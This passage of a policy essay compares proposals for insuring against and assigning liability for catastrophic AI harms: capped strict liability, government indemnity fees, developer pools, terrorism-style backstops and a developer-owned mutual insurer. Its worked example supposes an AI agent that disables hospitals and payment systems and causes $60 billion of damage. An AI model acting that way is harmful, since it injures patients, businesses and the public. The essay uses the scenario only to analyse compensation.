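Trout chooses strict liability because developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, especially as AI systems act with less supervision. Making the developer exclusively liable reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money, because one disaster does not lead to claims under many policies. But a business that ignored the developer's warnings would have little to fear from the victims, just as the maker of a defective reactor valve has little to fear from the victims of a nuclear accident.

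Trout defends the cap by arguing that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums without one and that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the cap is well above what a developer could pay and insurance is compulsory, victims should do better than under ordinary liability. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would make them do less instead.

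Compulsory insurance can also partly correct developers' underestimates of risk by charging them for it in advance. The developers that race ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. A voluntary scheme would tend to attract the riskiest developers, which would raise premiums for everyone else.

Weil objects that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. This is a strong objection to a low cap. Trout's version loses little deterrence as long as the cap stays above what developers can pay, but $200 billion may no longer be high enough.

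### Government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses that private insurers cannot cover, and charge them a fee for every large training run. The fee would rise with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the others to call a disaster likely but 30% do, those 30% earn the bonus. People who think a disaster is likely tend to believe that others underestimate how many share their view, so they can expect to earn the most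 by saying so.

Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout therefore proposes that most respondents be independent and that a developer's answers not count when setting that developer's fee. The proposal also includes fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. But honest experts can still be badly wrong, and Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

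Developers also could not lower a fee based only on effective compute by being careful. Trout criticises the old federal charges for indemnifying reactors for the same reason, since they depended only on a plant's power output. He mentions individual fees, which would be better, but the experts would then need to know how each developer tests and secures its models.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, matching developers' contributions with a formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This makes sense for research that helps the whole industry, because a developer that pays for it alone also helps its rivals.

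Trout prefers his fee to Weil's punitive damages because developers would know the cost in advance. He thinks jury estimates would be erratic and that developers might get a more reliable return from spending on lawyers than on safety work. A fee does give developers a clearer signal, but Trout's experts would have to judge a model before its developer had trained it, without the evidence from an actual failure that Weil's jury would have.

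### A $60 billion loss

Suppose an AI agent disables hospitals and payment systems and causes $60 billion of damage. Its developer can raise $20 billion to pay claims and has no insurance unless the law requires it.

Now suppose the law instead creates a nuclear-style pool of six developers. Each carries $1 billion of insurance and owes up to $2 billion more after any member's accident. Only the responsible developer's policy pays, so the pool yields $1 billion plus six times $2 billion, or $13 billion. The law also caps liability at this amount. All figures are in billions of dollars:

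| Rule | Responsible developer | Its insurer | The other five developers | Left to victims, or to taxpayers if Congress compensates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer was careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Negligence, and the developer was careless | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Uncapped strict liability | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Pool with a cap | 2 | 1 | 10 | 47 |
| Pool without a cap on the responsible developer | 20 | 1 | 10 | 29 |

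The capped pool guarantees victims some compensation even if the developer was careful or has almost no assets. But in this example it pays them $7 billion less than uncapped strict liability would, and the responsible developer keeps $18 billion. If that developer could have paid the full $60 billion, the cap would save it $58 billion. The last rule is much better for victims because it keeps the developer's ordinary liability and adds the pool to it.

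A pool of six developers would also spread the loss badly. To raise the $59 billion above the first policy, 95 reactors would owe about $620 million each, while six developers would owe $9.8 billion each. If two members of each pool went bankrupt, the AI pool would lose a third of its retrospective premiums and the nuclear pool about 2%. An AI disaster could frighten investors away from all six developers just as the payments came due. After a nuclear accident, most reactors could keep selling electricity unless regulators closed them.

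*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours having the government cover the excess, partly because the government can demand better security, transparency or a premium in return for a promise made in advance. The paper describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear system, though Congress has made no enforceable promise to pay for large reactors. If the chance of losing the $47 billion in this example were 1% a year, a fair premium for a binding promise to cover it would be $470 million a year, or about $78 million for each developer.

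*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes dividing the losses differently. Developers would buy compulsory private insurance, an industry pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. This would suit a pool of six better, but taxpayers would be exposed to most of the losses from a catastrophe.

### Whether trillion-dollar developers can pay

The largest companies may be able to raise more than the $20 billion assumed for the developer. Anthropic could probably pay a $60 billion judgment from the proceeds of its share offering until it spends that money on computers. After that, it could sell new shares if investors still thought the company was worth more than it owed.

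Starting from its first-day market value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's business would have to lose about 97% of its value before a $60 billion debt made it insolvent, 71% for a $500 billion debt, and 43% for $1 trillion. Falls of that size are plausible after a disaster, because much of the share price depends on profits years ahead, and customers could leave or a government could shut down the model. BP's shares lost about half their value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, yet the company survived and paid roughly $65 billion over the following years. Anthropic may find it harder to recover, because its customers could switch to a rival, while BP's still needed oil.

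Alphabet is in a stronger position because its advertising business would probably keep earning money after an AI disaster, though victims would need a claim that reached the parent company. The leading developers are therefore not obviously judgment-proof for a loss of $60 billion, and Shavell's problem applies much more to smaller developers. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, and a disaster on that scale would bankrupt any developer. Executives might also expect a government rescue, which would give them less reason to be careful.

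Requiring developers to carry a few billion dollars of insurance would do little to increase what Anthropic or Alphabet could pay in damages. It could still be useful if insurers made developers safer.

### When insurers make good regulators

Insurance tends to make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can still reduce harm if the company had poor incentives to begin with and the insurer does enough to correct them. An insurer might inspect the company, refuse to cover dangerous practices, leave some losses uninsured or pay for safety research.

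Trout's review of past cases and economic theory, published in December 2025, suggests that insurers help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, but they may not notice or care about a small chance of disaster for somebody else. He therefore favours a narrow requirement for a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer. He thinks a broad requirement to buy a little cover for everything would work less well. He would also ban pure captives (insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company) because they are not independent enough to restrain it.

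The strongest evidence on insurance comes from industries that developed over decades. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A government report estimated it at 1 in 20,000, and the insurers' estimate proved much closer to the actual rate. But nuclear premiums are now so low that the insurers' inspections probably matter more for safety than their prices do.

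Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. After a breach, lawyers provided by the insurer have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's legal risk but makes another breach more likely. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Trout agrees that insurers need legal support, including compulsory disclosure and liability without proof of fault, which would reduce the incentive to hide evidence.

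Weil has come to favour insurers over independent auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot with up to five verifiers. Weil objects that a verifier paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, must pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous developer. Under this approach, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge each model's safety itself.

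This works only up to the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion has no more at stake in a $60 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. Weil acknowledges that premiums would mostly not reflect extreme risks, so he would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

### Insurers' retreat and the terrorism model

Insurers are hesitant to take on this role. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, so it may have to pay other companies' losses as well as its own.

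*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that the safety standards insurers help spread could be lost. Model building codes, for example, have no legal force of their own, but states and cities usually adopt them, partly because insurers base prices on how well each community enforces them.

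Only some insurers have retreated from AI risk. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a RAND Corporation study of insurers' filings, which found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most do not mention them. This silence can leave insurers with claims they never priced, or customers disputing cover they thought they had. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for chatbot errors, but these policies provide much less cover than a developer would need for a catastrophe.

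Something similar happened with terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers lost $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Some large construction projects stalled because their lenders required this cover. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer it and having the government share their losses after a large attack. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million. The scheme covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

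Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the government requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for severe AI risks. This would be cheap and could begin before Congress agreed on any new liability rules. The government also shares insurers' losses from terrorism, which is a riskier model for AI. A building's owner can do little to prevent a terrorist attack, but an AI developer chooses how to train and contain its models. Subsidised cover could therefore encourage developers to take more dangerous risks, unless the government charged for it and attached safety conditions.

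### The plan for a mutual insurer

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. With its members' money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow for this work and that most lawsuits end in settlements instead of expert investigations.

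Trout had described the mutual's basic design in January. It would be a nonprofit owned by the developers it insured. Each developer would pay according to its activities and their risk, and no single member would control the board. Federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a rival arbitrarily. If developers refused to join, the government could make them buy catastrophe cover and make insurers supply it through a joint pool.

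Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have a business interest in AI insurance. Their *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* identifies Kvist as chief executive and co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Dattani as another co-founder. Trout consulted for AIUC and later became a research fellow there. He says that he finished the research behind his 2025 study before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

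AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits, according to VentureBeat. It raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani sits on the board of METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. A mutual would need standards, audits and risk models, so it would be an obvious customer for AIUC, and Anthropic would be an obvious member. These connections are a good reason to open any contracts between the mutual and AIUC to competition and to have people from outside the AI industry on the mutual's board, though they do not make the argument wrong.

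A voluntary mutual would have other problems. The richest developers could insure themselves, as Google and Microsoft already do through captive insurers, and leave weaker companies to share the risk. The mutual also could not credibly threaten to cancel a member's cover unless regulators, customers or lenders required that cover. A mutual owned by six developers would mainly move money among them, so it would need reinsurance or outside investors to pay for much larger losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

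### Objections to both plans

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. In Weil's hypothetical clinical trial, raising the estimated risk from 0.02% to 2% raises total punitive damages from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil argues that any safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that jury errors matter little if they are not biased in one direction. But even if jury errors are unbiased, bankruptcy can make developers pay less than they owe on average. A developer with $10 billion that is equally likely to face either award would owe an average of $10.1 billion but pay an average of only $5.1 billion. Insurers can charge more when they are uncertain, which gives developers a reason to provide better evidence, but an insurer that badly underestimates the risk can also go bankrupt.

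Insurers may also face many losses at once. Ordinary insurance works well when one customer's accident does not make another's more likely, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model. Trout's examples are the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, and a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, which cost tens of billions. Making only the developer liable would help if ordinary policies also excluded the same losses, as they do for nuclear accidents, but not if the disaster caused a financial crash that reduced the value of insurers' investments.

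Both plans are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Under Weil's rules, a developer might be liable if terrorists used a modified copy to build a biological weapon, but would not be if its release helped a rival catch up and the rival then caused an accident. Weil would require insurers to reassess a developer before it published a model. But commercial liability policies usually last a year, while published copies can remain in use indefinitely, so either the original premium would have to cover harm long after release or a later insurer would have to take on that risk. Exclusive liability would be especially severe for developers of open-weight models, because they would pay for harm from modifications they could neither see nor stop.

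Harm can also cross borders. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. Even if a court orders a foreign developer to pay, it may be unable to collect. Weil would like countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's judgments, though he concedes that this may not be feasible. If a government took over AI development, liability would be weaker still, because governments can often refuse to be sued and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

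No court could compensate the victims of human extinction, and Trout notes that even governments could not pay the damages. Fees on training runs and damages for near misses can at least make developers pay before such a catastrophe. But a company or government that expects to gain enormous power from AGI might accept almost any fee. Weil concedes that if near misses are also rare, society may need a regulator that approves models before release, as the FDA does for drugs.
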